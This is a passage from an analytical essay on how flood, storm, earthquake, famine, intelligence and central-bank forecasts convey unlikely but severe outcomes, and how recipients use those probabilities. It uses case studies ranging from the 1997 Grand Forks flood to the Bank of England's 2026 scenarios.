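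The researchers also removed much of what makes real decisions difficult. They told players exactly what a precaution would cost and how much they could lose, and made sure the probabilities were right. Even the lowest probabilities at which a precaution was worth its cost were around 10%, far above the 3% in the Puerto Rico forecast or the 0.5% in the model of Pearl Harbor.

Most of the games also involved a single yes-or-no event that every player already had in mind. They tested whether people decide better when a known danger comes with a probability, but not how people respond when a warning mentions a danger they had not considered, which is central to the case against reporting only the most likely hypothesis. A more direct experiment would tell some participants that the river town will most likely stay dry, give others all three scenarios with their probabilities and losses, and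 compare how many in each group move people to high ground.

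## Warning services in operation: floods, storms, earthquakes and famine

In 1997, Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, stood behind levees on opposite sides of the Red River of the North. Forecasters gave the two towns a single expected crest, the highest level the river would reach, and the water rose more than five feet above it.

### One number at Grand Forks

On February 27, 1997, the US National Weather Service published a numerical outlook for the spring thaw on the Red River at Grand Forks. It expected the river to crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet if a normal amount fell. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) reports that city officials added a three-foot buffer to the higher figure and prepared for 52 feet. The river crested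 at 54.35 feet. The *Executive Summary* of the National Weather Service's review estimates the damage in and around Grand Forks and East Grand Forks at $3.6 billion. The flood killed nobody directly, but the City of Grand Forks' *1997 Flood* records that 90% of Grand Forks had to evacuate and that the city had no drinkable water for 23 days.

The figure of 49 feet was roughly a median. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another part of the review, notes that the river reached or passed the higher outlook figure in 6 of the 12 years with an outlook between 1980 and 1997. Many readers took the two figures as the lowest and highest levels possible. The number was also reassuring because the city had survived the 1979 flood, when the forecast was also 49 feet and proved almost exactly right. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* points out that nobody had worked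 out a scenario for above-average precipitation.

Forecasters could have judged from past errors how thin the buffer was. The National Research Council cites errors of about 10% in earlier floods at East Grand Forks, or about five feet for a flood of this size. If 49 feet was the median and errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of five feet, the river had a 27% chance of passing 52 feet. With a standard deviation of three feet, the chance was still 16%. Both figures are rough because the records contained no flood this high, but they are too large to ignore when a levee failure would cost billions.

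Repetition made the forecast seem surer than it was. The National Weather Service's timeline shows that on April 3 the model pointed to a crest that might be well below 49 feet, but forecasters were reluctant to lower the figure. A blizzard on April 5 and 6 then added one to three inches of precipitation. Forecasters needed about a week to assess its effect, and meanwhile they kept citing 49 feet, now without the condition about normal precipitation. Residents had expected the storm to raise the forecast, so the unchanged number may have persuaded them that the storm didn't matter. The forecast then rose in steps, with the river close behind:

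| Time | River level | Forecast crest |
|---|---|---|
| April 14, afternoon | 43.7 feet | 50 feet |
| April 16, evening | 48.8 feet | 50 to 50.5 feet |
| April 17, evening | 50.9 feet | 51.5 to 52 feet |
| April 18, morning | 52.0 feet | 53 feet |
| April 18, evening | 52.6 feet | 54 feet |

The levees failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet. Each new forecast had encouraged crews to raise them another foot, until it was too late to shift their effort to critical facilities and higher neighborhoods. Fargo, upstream, gave up some streets to save others, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything. Trying to save everything made sense if the crest was certain to stay below 52 feet, but it would have been much harder to defend if officials had known of a one in six chance that the river would go higher.

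The Red River forecasters had no probabilities to give because their model couldn't run the ensemble method that the weather service was already using that spring on the Des Moines River. Staff added verbal qualifications to their forecasts, but many users still had what the reviewers called a "false sense of precision".

An ensemble that varied only the future rain and snow would also have given too narrow a probability distribution, because a large part of the error came from converting the river's flow into a height. Forecasters do this with a rating curve, which relates the two using past measurements. No measurements existed above the 1979 record, so the computer extended the curve, and the extension gave heights that were too low. A later analysis found a gap of about 3.8 feet between the predicted and actual heights, and attributed 2 feet of it to effects of the river's very gentle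 slope and 0.8 feet to bridges. The Army Corps of Engineers had a better curve, drawn up for a project it never built, but this became known only after the flood.

Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, blames both forecasters and officials for planning around what they thought most likely and giving too little thought to the worst case. He calls this "probability-thinking" and recommends "possibility-thinking", much as Proctor did for intelligence analysts. But the officials at Grand Forks never received a probability. If they had been told that the water had a 16 or 27% chance of rising above the levees, they would have paid more attention to the worst case and had a basis for deciding how much to spend preparing for it.

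The warnings prompted some useful action. The early outlook helped the Corps obtain $8 million for flood-fighting, and flood insurance sales rose sharply after an official told a press conference in March to expect "more water than you've ever seen before".

The weather service later began to publish the chance of different crests in its spring outlooks. Its officials told MPR News (*Lessons from the flood*, 2007) that they now stressed uncertainty more strongly and used the flood as a case study. Daily forecasts changed more slowly. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) found that emergency managers still received a single expected water level for each of the next four days. The uncertainty could be several feet, and the forecasts tended to be too low.

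### The British warning matrix

British services raise the warning level for an unlikely outcome if it would be severe enough. The Met Office, the national weather service, colors its warnings yellow, amber or red according to how likely the effects of bad weather are and how serious they would be. The *Weather warnings guide* explains that a yellow warning may mean that moderate disruption is likely, or that much worse disruption is possible but far less likely. A red warning means that severe, dangerous weather is very likely.

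The Flood Forecasting Centre, which the Met Office runs with England's Environment Agency, has used a similar matrix for England and Wales. The April 2026 guide to the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* assigns the colors like this:

| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | green | yellow | amber | red |
| Medium | green | yellow | amber | amber |
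| Low | green | green | yellow | amber |
| Very low | green | green | yellow | yellow |

In the bottom row, an unlikely disaster can still trigger a warning. On June 14, 2025, for example, the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* (2025) told emergency services that significant surface flooding was "possible but not expected" in parts of northern England, and rated the overall risk as low. A forecast of only the most likely weather might have mentioned just heavy showers.

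The statement describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the centre's term for the upper range of what may occur, rather than the forecasters' best estimate. According to the guide, readers should expect floods to often be less severe than this. "Reasonable" excludes outcomes too improbable to plan for, but the definition gives no percentage, so one forecaster could set the cutoff at 10% and another at 2%.

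Different risks can get the same color. If the river town were in England, the failure of its wall would be a severe impact, and chances of 1% and 5% would presumably both count as very low. The town would be yellow in both cases, although the manager should lay sandbags in one and move people in the other. It would also be yellow if minor flooding were probable and the wall were in no danger. The centre therefore asks users to look at the combination of likelihood and impact instead of the color.

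The guide also uses one verbal label for two different likelihoods. Its table of terms defines "possible but not expected" as a very low likelihood, but a few lines later the same phrase describes a low likelihood of severe flooding, which is amber instead of yellow. The Met Office also doesn't use the whole matrix for every hazard. It issues extreme heat warnings only for medium and high likelihoods, according to its *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?*, so people get no early yellow warning of an unlikely but dangerous heat wave.

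In October 2026 the Met Office, the Flood Forecasting Centre and the UK's four flood agencies introduced a common matrix. Before the change, Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026) explained in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* that the agencies used and described their matrices differently, and that Storm Bert and other recent storms had shown the need for consistent messages. They were also testing whether ensembles could make judgments of likelihood more objective.

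Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps* reports that the new weather warning matrix has a percentage beside each level of likelihood. The update also fixes a technical fault that put some warnings in the wrong category. Phone systems sort alerts by the word for the impact and ignore the color, and the old British words didn't match the international ones. The new matrix has not yet been used for a full winter, so evidence about its effects is not yet available.

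There is some evidence about the old one. Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, showed imaginary wind warnings to 550 residents of London and Yorkshire. One group saw only colors. The others also saw a description of the likelihood and impact, either alone or with the matrix. These two groups rated two kinds of amber warning, one for moderate effects that were likely and one for severe effects that were unlikely. The table gives their average concern on a scale from 0 to 100:

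| What people saw | Amber: moderate and likely | Amber: severe but unlikely | Red: severe and likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 54 (a single amber warning) | 54 (the same warning) | 71 |
| Color and text | 51 | 46 | 71 |
| Color, text and matrix | 61 | 54 | 73 |

The matrix assigns the two amber warnings the same level of risk, but people worried less about the severe but unlikely one, trusted it less and were slightly less inclined to act on it. They also rated its effects as less severe, although the warning described them as more severe. Adding text to the color reduced concern about this warning, and adding the matrix as well restored it to its earlier level. Similarly, stating a small chance made people less careful on LeClerc's night of extreme cold.

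These people were not necessarily wrong, since someone who can cancel a trip an hour before leaving may sensibly wait if the danger is unlikely. Also, Taylor and colleagues measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when the wind rises.

Colors alone also confused some people. About a quarter of those who saw only colors worried more about a yellow warning than an amber one. *Communicating impacts in flood warnings and forecasting*, which reports research for official flood warnings, likewise found that people were unsure whether a higher warning level meant a worse flood or a more certain one.

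### A flood height with a one in ten chance

When a hurricane threatens, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a map of possible flooding from storm surge, the seawater that the storm pushes ashore. At each point on normally dry land, the map shows the depth that the water has about a 10% chance of exceeding.

To find that depth, a computer model called P-Surge starts from the official forecast and creates hundreds of versions of the storm, with different tracks, speeds, strengths and sizes. The center's past forecast errors determine how widely the versions differ and how much weight each one gets. A second model, SLOSH, calculates the flooding each version would cause. The computer then ranks the depths at each point and finds the one that only 10% of the versions, by weight, exceed.

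Suppose 300 of 500 equally weighted versions leave a street dry. The most likely outcome there is no flooding. But if exactly 50 versions put more than 9 feet of water in the street, the map shows 9 feet.

The center calls this a reasonable worst case and the height people should prepare for. It has to publish the first map about two days before the storm arrives, when an error of a few dozen miles in the track can move the deepest water from one bay to the next. A map of the central forecast would show many places as dry even though they have a substantial chance of deep flooding. A map of the depths with a 1% chance of being exceeded would show most of the threatened coast under water that few places would actually get. The 10% threshold is a compromise between these errors, and another service could reasonably choose 5% or 20%.

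That choice suits some users better than others. Anyone who prepares for exactly the height on the map is acting as if their cost-loss ratio were 10%. A hospital with a ratio of 1% should prepare for deeper water. The center also publishes the chances of surge above particular heights, so the hospital can choose its own level if it knows those figures exist.

People can also mistake the map for a picture of one storm. A hurricane that comes ashore at the northern end of a coast won't bring its deepest surge to the southern end. So most of the colored area will get less water than the map shows, even when the probabilities are right.

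For days in September 2022, the central forecast track for Hurricane Ian pointed toward the Tampa Bay area, but Ian came ashore about 100 miles farther south, near Fort Myers. On the day of landfall, the center forecast a surge of 12 to 18 feet for that stretch of coast. Its final report estimates that water stood 10 to 15 feet above ground at Fort Myers Beach and attributes 41 deaths to the surge.

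Lee County, which includes Fort Myers, had an emergency plan that provided for evacuating the most exposed areas at a 10% chance of a six-foot storm surge. The New York Times reported that forecasts had reached that threshold by Sunday night, three days before landfall, but the county did not order any evacuations until Tuesday morning. Florida's governor defended the timing by pointing out that the forecasts had centered on Tampa. The county had a probability and a rule for using it, but still seems to have waited until the most likely track came closer.

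Checking the 10% would take many storms, because neighboring places flood together and each hurricane is close to a single trial.

### Japan's megaquake advisories

Japan warns the public about a possible great earthquake even when it will almost certainly not happen during the warning period. The Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast, has produced great earthquakes about every 100 to 150 years, and the government estimated in 2025 that the worst one could kill up to 298,000 people. On August 8, 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake near the trough's western end, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory about a possible megaquake there. The advisory stayed in force for a week. Officials put the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more in the next seven days at one in several hundred, compared with about one in 1,000 in a normal week.

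The higher figure comes from a count by government advisers, who examined 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide. In six cases, or 0.4%, an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more followed in the same area within a week. The figure is therefore a global average and is not specific to the Nankai Trough.

The figure for a normal week matches the government's long-term forecast at the time, a 70 to 80% chance of a great Nankai earthquake within 30 years, which is roughly 0.1% a week if spread evenly. But in September 2025 the government's earthquake committee replaced that single estimate with two, 60 to 90% or more by one method and 20 to 50% by another. A 20% chance over 30 years is only about 0.014% a week. The earthquake of August 2024 may therefore have raised the danger fourfold or nearly thirtyfold, depending on the long-term estimate. The advisory's own figure of one in several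 hundred doesn't depend on that estimate, and it is the figure that matters for deciding what to do.

The government asked people to check their supplies and escape routes and otherwise carry on as usual, but many went further. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida canceled a trip to Central Asia, bullet trains slowed down on part of the line between Tokyo and Osaka, and some towns closed their beaches during the summer holidays. The resort town of Shirahama estimated that it lost about 500 million yen. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, projected that travel spending would fall by about 196 billion yen.

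Whether that was too much depends on how many lives a week of readiness could save. The advisory meant that the chance of an earthquake was about 0.3 percentage points higher than usual, which adds about 900 expected deaths if the earthquake was as bad as the government's worst case. If readiness prevented a tenth of them, it would save 90 lives on average, at about 2.2 billion yen each. Most magnitude 8 earthquakes would kill far fewer people than the worst case, so the cost per life saved would be higher. However, nearly all of the expense came from canceled holidays. Checking an escape route costs almost nothing and may provide much of the benefit.

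Critics complained that local governments had too little guidance and that neighboring towns responded in opposite ways. A year later, the Cabinet Office revised its guidelines to help towns and businesses decide what to keep open. Robert Geller, an emeritus professor of seismology at the University of Tokyo, told CNN that the advisory had nothing to do with science, because nobody can tell in advance whether an earthquake is a foreshock of a larger one. He is right that nobody can tell, but a 0.4% chance already accounts for this, since it means that more than 99 out of 100 such earthquakes are not foreshocks of a great one.

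Japan has a second system for the ocean trenches off Hokkaido and northern Honshu, where a large earthquake can precede a larger one. On March 9, 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off the northeast coast, two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake and tsunami that left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. The agency issued its first advisory under this system on December 9, 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori. The advisory covered 182 municipalities and gave about a 1% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week, and none occurred in that time.

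The agency expects to issue these northern advisories about once every two years. If each has a 1% chance of being followed by a great earthquake, that will happen about once every 200 years on average, so nobody will live long enough to check the 1% against the agency's own record. The laboratory studies also did not test how people respond to false alarms this frequent.

The government matches the precaution to the probability, in line with the cost-loss rule. If an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more broke one part of the Nankai Trough, the agency would issue a stronger warning, because the chance of a second great earthquake within a week would be about 7%. People who couldn't outrun a tsunami would then have to leave home for a week.

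### Famine as a second statement

Famine monitors kept the most likely scenario as their main product and added a warning beside it. UN agencies, governments and aid groups use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) to agree on how hungry a population is. It has five phases, from minimal hunger to famine. To classify an area as in famine, analysts generally need evidence that at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, about 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 are dying each day from hunger or from hunger combined with disease.

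Food security analysts classify each area's current phase, then project its phase over the coming months under the most likely scenario. If they expect an emergency (Phase 4), the map shows the area in the Phase 4 color whether the probability of famine is 1% or 40%. Donors need to know that probability because food aid can take months to arrive.

The IPC added a "risk of famine" statement to deal with this. Analysts use it when famine is not the most likely outcome but has a realistic chance of occurring if conditions become worse than they expect, for instance because fighting closes a supply route. The statement appears alongside the classification and doesn't change an area's phase. It gives no probability, so a donor can't tell whether "realistic" means 10% or 40%.

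In May 2025 the IPC projected that the whole Gaza Strip would be in Phase 4 until the end of September, and separately warned of a risk of famine. On August 22 it reported that famine was occurring in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, a finding that Israel's government rejected. According to the IPC, the main projection had been too mild for that area, but the separate warning had covered what happened.

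In December 2025, after a ceasefire had let in more food, the IPC reported that no part of the Gaza Strip was still in famine, but that the entire strip would be at risk of famine until mid-April 2026 if fighting resumed and both aid and commercial supplies stopped. This is more useful than only mentioning a risk, because an aid agency can watch for the two conditions and position food in advance. The IPC didn't estimate how likely the conditions were. They depended on decisions by governments and armed groups, and the climate panel left probabilities out of its emissions scenarios because of the same difficulty.

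The best evidence on the system's accuracy is a 2025 Nature Food study by Erin Lentz and colleagues, which found that assessments of current hunger tend to be too low. They reexamined assessments made between 2017 and 2023 and estimated that 293 million people had been in Phase 3 or worse, compared with an official total of 227 million. An area moves into Phase 3 when 20% of its people reach that level, and suspiciously many assessments put the share just below 20%. The study didn't test the projections or the famine statements, but it suggests that a committee that must agree on one phase tends to choose the milder one when evidence conflicts. This makes a separate statement about the worse outcome more valuable.

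### A number, a percentile or a color

Each service shows the unlikely outcome in a different form, and each form leaves the reader without something she might need:

| Warning | What it shows of the unlikely outcome | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Red River outlook, 1997 | Nothing | How likely the river was to pass the levees |
| British matrix | A color that combines likelihood and severity | From the color alone, which combination produced it |
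| US surge map | The height with a 10% chance of being exceeded | The most likely height, and how much worse the last 10% could be |
| Japanese advisories | A numerical chance | How much damage the earthquake would do, and which precautions are worth their cost |
| IPC famine statement | A description in words | How likely famine is |

A numerical probability lets recipients decide for themselves, as the cost-loss rule recommends, but Japanese towns given the same number made opposite decisions. The surge map is easier to act on because a family can compare the 9 feet shown on it with the height of its own floor, but the hurricane center has already decided for the family how much risk to accept. A color can be understood at a glance and reaches people who will never open a matrix, but it may prompt the wrong precaution. A service can use more than one of these formats. The British matrix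 now has percentages as well as colors, and the hurricane center publishes its probabilities along with its map.

These five histories can't show which form of warning works best, because the hazards differ as much as the warnings do. Leaving home before a hurricane is far more expensive than keeping a bag by the door after an earthquake. A single history also can't show what people would have done with a different warning. If officials in Grand Forks had known of a 16% chance, the city might have flooded just as badly, because they might still have lacked the time or clay to build higher, or the will to abandon a neighborhood.

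A warning that helps prevent a disaster can later be counted as a false alarm. In September 2022 the IPC projected famine in two districts of Somalia before the end of the year. Aid increased, and the districts didn't reach the famine thresholds, although a later study estimated that the drought had caused 43,000 deaths across the country that year. The projection may have been wrong, or the aid it prompted may have prevented a famine. A tally of hits and misses would count it as an error in both cases. Researchers would need similar districts that received no such warning to distinguish between these explanations, but nobody would deliberately withhold a famine warning to make that comparison.

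Services could learn more by testing different forms of the same warning. For a minor hazard such as icy roads, a weather service could send a color alone to some randomly chosen districts and a color with a percentage to others, then compare traffic and accidents. It could also introduce a new format in one region at a time, in random order. The British agencies announced their new matrix as a single national change in October 2026, so any difference from earlier winters could come from the matrix or from different storms.

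## What recipients ask for and how they use it

Decision makers may ignore the probabilities in a warning. In early 1975 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Zvi Lanir, who led a new planning center in Israel's foreign ministry, gave Foreign Minister Yigal Allon a report full of probabilities. Lanir and Kahneman (2006) recall in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* that neither Allon nor his director-general showed much interest in the numbers.

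### A minister and 22 dangers

US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was trying to broker an agreement between Israel and Egypt. He told the Israeli government that the CIA expected dire consequences if the talks failed. Allon was skeptical and wanted his own analysis. He and Lanir settled on five possible outcomes: the talks could succeed, fail over Egypt's demands for itself, fail over Egypt's demands involving other Arab states, fail because of Israeli rigidity, or end early with the United States blaming nobody.

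The team then listed 22 events that might worry a leader, such as all-out war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan. Each event had to pass a "clairvoyance test": it had to be defined clearly enough that someone who could see the future would know for certain whether it happened. Over two days, graduate students interviewed 19 analysts, academics and ministry officials for about three hours each. They asked how likely each event was by the end of 1975 under the different outcomes. The experts arrived at a number by comparing a bet on the event with a bet on a wheel of fortune. If an expert found the two bets equally attractive when a fifth of the wheel won, they were giving the event a 20% chance.

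The report had fewer than 2,000 words and sorted the events by how much they depended on the talks:

| Effect of the talks on the event's probability | Number of events |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Success or failure mattered, but the reason for failure did not | 7 |
| The reason for failure mattered | 3 |

The main danger of failure was a higher chance of war, although the experts did not think war likely. The director-general was unimpressed by the figure for Syria: "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." His response shocked Lanir and Kahneman. The war of 1973 had killed more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers in three weeks. If another war were as deadly, ten percentage points of extra risk would mean about 230 expected deaths. Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting". He said the report had helped him because a few of its judgments and arguments had surprised him and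 made him think harder.

Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis because the readers cared so little about the numbers, while Lanir stopped trusting the numbers because he had seen how hard the experts found the questions. When they reread the report decades later, they concluded Lanir's doubts were justified. The probabilities were implausibly close to 50%, and the experts seemed to have answered an easier question, whether failed talks would directly cause an event. They thought failed talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance of regime change in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, although they would surely have agreed that a war would endanger both regimes.

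That evidence of confusion is a little weaker than Lanir and Kahneman suggest. Suppose that failed talks raise the chance of war from 10% to 20%, and that a regime has a 30% chance of falling if there is a war and 5% if there isn't. Its overall chance of falling then rises only from 7.5% to 10%, and experts who rounded their answers could have missed so small a change.

The experiment involved only two readers and some poor estimates, so it can't show how officials would treat good ones. It is still awkward for advocates of numerical probabilities, because the director-general didn't know the estimates were poor and dismissed the increase because it looked small. Allon learned from some of the report's judgments and arguments but was indifferent to the exact figures, so rougher estimates might have served him just as well.

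Lanir and Kahneman still recommend a short list of dangers with a probability for each. They compare it to the dials in a cockpit, where a pilot needs to notice when a needle moves. Even if the probabilities are inaccurate, a leader may learn something useful from an unexpected change in one of them.

### "Low probability" in October 1973

Israelis lost confidence in their intelligence services after Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise on October 6, 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure, found that military intelligence had begun to doubt its assessment the day before the attack. Yet military intelligence continued to rate war as "low probability" and even "lower than low".

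An intelligence document from the eve of the Yom Kippur War listed many signs that Egypt and Syria were ready to attack, but concluded in its 40th paragraph that Egypt probably did not intend to resume fighting. Five of the six senior analysts who covered the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who relied on the document did not know this. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan told the commission that he had never heard anyone dispute the military intelligence chief's estimate, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

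With a numerical probability, the government could have weighed the expected benefit of calling up the reserves against the drawbacks. Suppose that an early call-up would have prevented a quarter of the 2,300 deaths, or 575. It would then have saved about 29 lives on average if the chance of war was 5%, and about three if it was 0.5%. Both chances can be described as "low probability", but ministers might have accepted the expense, and the risk of appearing to prepare an attack, only at the higher one.

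However, a probability from Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, would only have made a mistaken view more precise. It was more important for Israel's ministers to hear that his analysts disagreed. The ministers heard only one opinion, whereas Obama at least heard his advisers' conflicting estimates of the odds that bin Laden was in Abbottabad.

They were also wrong about the evidence behind it. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), only Zeira could authorize certain "special means" of collecting intelligence, and he refused until the morning of the attack, although worried officers repeatedly begged him to turn them on. Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, thought the special means were already operating and had found nothing useful.

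That misunderstanding could have changed their estimate considerably. Suppose they started with a 20% chance of war, and that working devices would pick up nothing 20% of the time before an attack and 90% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, silence would lower the chance of war to about 5% if the devices were working, but leave it at 20% if they were off. A statement of confidence that listed the main sources and whether each was working could have exposed the mistake.

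### What people like and what they understand

Asking people which kind of forecast they prefer can lead a service to choose the wrong one. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including financial journalists and central bank staff. The formats included a single path for inflation, fan charts (which surround the most likely path with shaded bands for less likely outcomes) and displays that resembled a car's speedometer.

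Both groups found the single path easiest to understand. The public rated it 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for the fan chart and 3.3 for the speedometer. But half of the public thought the single path showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty.

A central bank that chose the most popular format would have picked the single path, which misled people most about uncertainty. When members of the public were asked how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range, the share who answered correctly was 50 percentage points higher with the fan chart than with the single path, and 42 points higher with the speedometer. The shading did not hide the most likely value, which about 80% of the public could identify in every format.

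Intelligence analysts may favor verbal probabilities more than their readers do. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel reported two experiments in 2023, with 481 and 624 participants, of whom 41 were analysts. Most of the other participants preferred numerical probabilities to verbal ones, while the analysts were about evenly split, though most people in both groups considered numbers more informative. Both groups also confused probability with confidence, so a reader may take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" even when an agency has defined both terms.

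Emergency managers also have difficulty with probabilities. Kris Wernstedt and colleagues surveyed county emergency managers across the United States and reported in 2019 that even experienced ones took mental shortcuts. The managers' choices varied with the forecast's format and with whether it described outcomes as gains or losses. For a 2020 paper, Louise Arnal and colleagues interviewed flood duty officers at England's Environment Agency, who already allowed for uncertainty in their work. The officers saw an opportunity in probabilistic forecasts, which can give earlier notice of a flood, but also a challenge, because an officer must still decide whether to issue a warning.

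The public can misunderstand probabilities, as forecasters who withhold them often argue. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had asked 750 people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Most New Yorkers gave the standard answer, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. Many Europeans thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. They understood percentages but did not know what this one referred to, and a forecaster can explain that in a few words.

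The UK Met Office used an online game to test the belief that the public can't use probabilities. The game was about an ice-cream seller who had to plan around the weather, and more than 8,000 people played it. Elisabeth Stephens and colleagues, who analyzed the results in 2019, found that information about uncertainty greatly improved players' decisions and did not confuse them when it added nothing useful. The players were volunteers, so they may have been more comfortable with numbers than most people, but the result is hard to reconcile with that belief.

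### The Bank of England's fan charts

In the 1990s, the Bank of England began publishing fan charts, which show the probabilities of different outcomes for inflation and growth. After large forecasting errors during the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), concluded that fan charts had outlived their usefulness and advised the Bank to stop publishing them.

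One of Bernanke's reasons was how the Bank made the fan charts. Staff based the width of each fan on the Bank's forecasting errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen the fan or tilt it to one side. Bernanke found little or no data behind these adjustments and thought they conveyed "a false sense of precision". The committee also didn't systematically adjust the charts for inflation, unemployment and growth together, although a change in one should affect the others.

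His other reason was that few people paid attention to the charts. He and his team conducted about 60 interviews with individuals and small groups, and most of those from the media and financial markets saw little value in the charts as a way to communicate. News reports rarely showed the charts.

The complaint about ad hoc adjustments applies to the Bank's method, not to probability distributions in general. The lack of attention is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to publish distributions. But people may still be able to read a fan chart when they see one, and the public in the experiment by McMahon and colleagues did so fairly well.

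Bernanke recommended that the Bank supplement its most likely forecast with alternative scenarios, a record of its past errors, and a description in words of the main risks. In effect, he advised it to keep describing several outcomes but to stop attaching a numerical probability to each range. The Bank committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

Scenarios do solve one problem with fan charts. A fan chart suits an economy with one most likely path and errors on either side, but in 2020 the outlook depended on whether a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive in time. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) uses this example to show that a chart centered on the average of two very different futures may be a poor guide to either. Of the 25 central banks the article covers, about 45% published scenarios in 2025, up from about 25% before the pandemic,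 but almost 75% still published fan charts. Most central banks that use fan charts have therefore not followed the Bank of England.

The new approach soon faced a difficult test. The February edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) had a central projection as well as scenarios. The committee also considered how well different paths for interest rates would insure against bad outcomes, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026). Then a conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices. In April the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast:

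| Scenario | Energy prices | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow the path implied by futures markets | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
| B | Stay higher for longer | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

The April report's summary and overview gave no probability for any of the three scenarios. A homeowner choosing a mortgage might have assumed that each had a one in three chance. In *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech given that June, committee member Alan Taylor explained that staff had based Scenario C on roughly the 95th percentile of energy prices implied by options markets. Options prices therefore implied about a one in 20 chance of energy prices at least that high.

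Taylor also showed that the Bank had published only three of nine possible scenarios. Each scenario combined one of three sizes of energy shock with one of three responses of wages and prices. He argued that dropping a chart doesn't remove the uncertainty ("even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there") and suggested that the Bank could add guidance on how likely the scenarios were.

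Taylor says the reaction to the April report was mostly positive. Former committee members also support the new approach, according to Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*. But approval from economists does not show that households and businesses understand the scenarios or make better decisions with them. By July the Bank of England was again publishing a central projection alongside its scenarios.

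A second experiment by McMahon and colleagues, based on about 1,600 responses, suggests that people lose less faith in a forecaster who has admitted she could be wrong, a benefit the Bank may have lost. Participants predicted inflation, saw a central bank's forecast as either a single path or a fan chart, and then learned that the forecast had missed. Before the miss, predictions in the fan chart group were about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than those in the single-path group. After the most damaging misses, they were up to 0.25 points closer.

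The benefit may be brief, because the two groups no longer differed significantly once the bank had updated its forecast. The experiment didn't include scenarios, so it is evidence for choosing a fan chart over a single path, but not over the Bank's present format.

### Objections from inside institutions

Some officials suspect that analysts use probabilities to hedge. An analyst who gives war a 30% chance can claim to have been right whether or not it comes. She can't do that over 100 such forecasts, because war should follow about 30 of them. But this check works only if somebody compares the forecasts with what happened, and most intelligence agencies don't. Vague words make hedging easier than numbers do, because nobody can say how often a "low probability" event should occur. So does a list of scenarios without probabilities, because almost any outcome will resemble one of them.

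Military planners may also prefer to wait until a warning leaves no room for doubt. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) describes a meeting at which US officers tried for more than 90 minutes to define "unambiguous warning" and came no closer to agreeing. Copple argues that military plans should not depend on receiving such a warning.

Israel's plans in 1973 relied on 48 hours of clear notice, enough to call up the reserves and move them to the border. Military intelligence watched Egypt's air force closely because it assumed that Egypt would not go to war without the means to strike deep into Israel. Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal until Israeli analysts were used to seeing troops there, and shortly before the attack it announced that it was releasing 20,000 reservists. Egypt only had to create enough doubt to delay the Israeli call-up, so it did not need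 to hide its preparations completely.

Copple wants planners to act on ambiguous warnings but doesn't specify how likely an attack must be before they act. The cost-loss rule provides that threshold. A 5% chance of war might justify canceling leave and checking equipment, while a full call-up might require a 20% chance. Copple also associates unambiguous warning with high confidence, which mixes up confidence and probability.

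Most of Copple's examples are attacks that surprised someone, so they don't show how often similar signs led to nothing. One example also shows that recipients may not believe a correct warning. American and British agencies predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Germany and France did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

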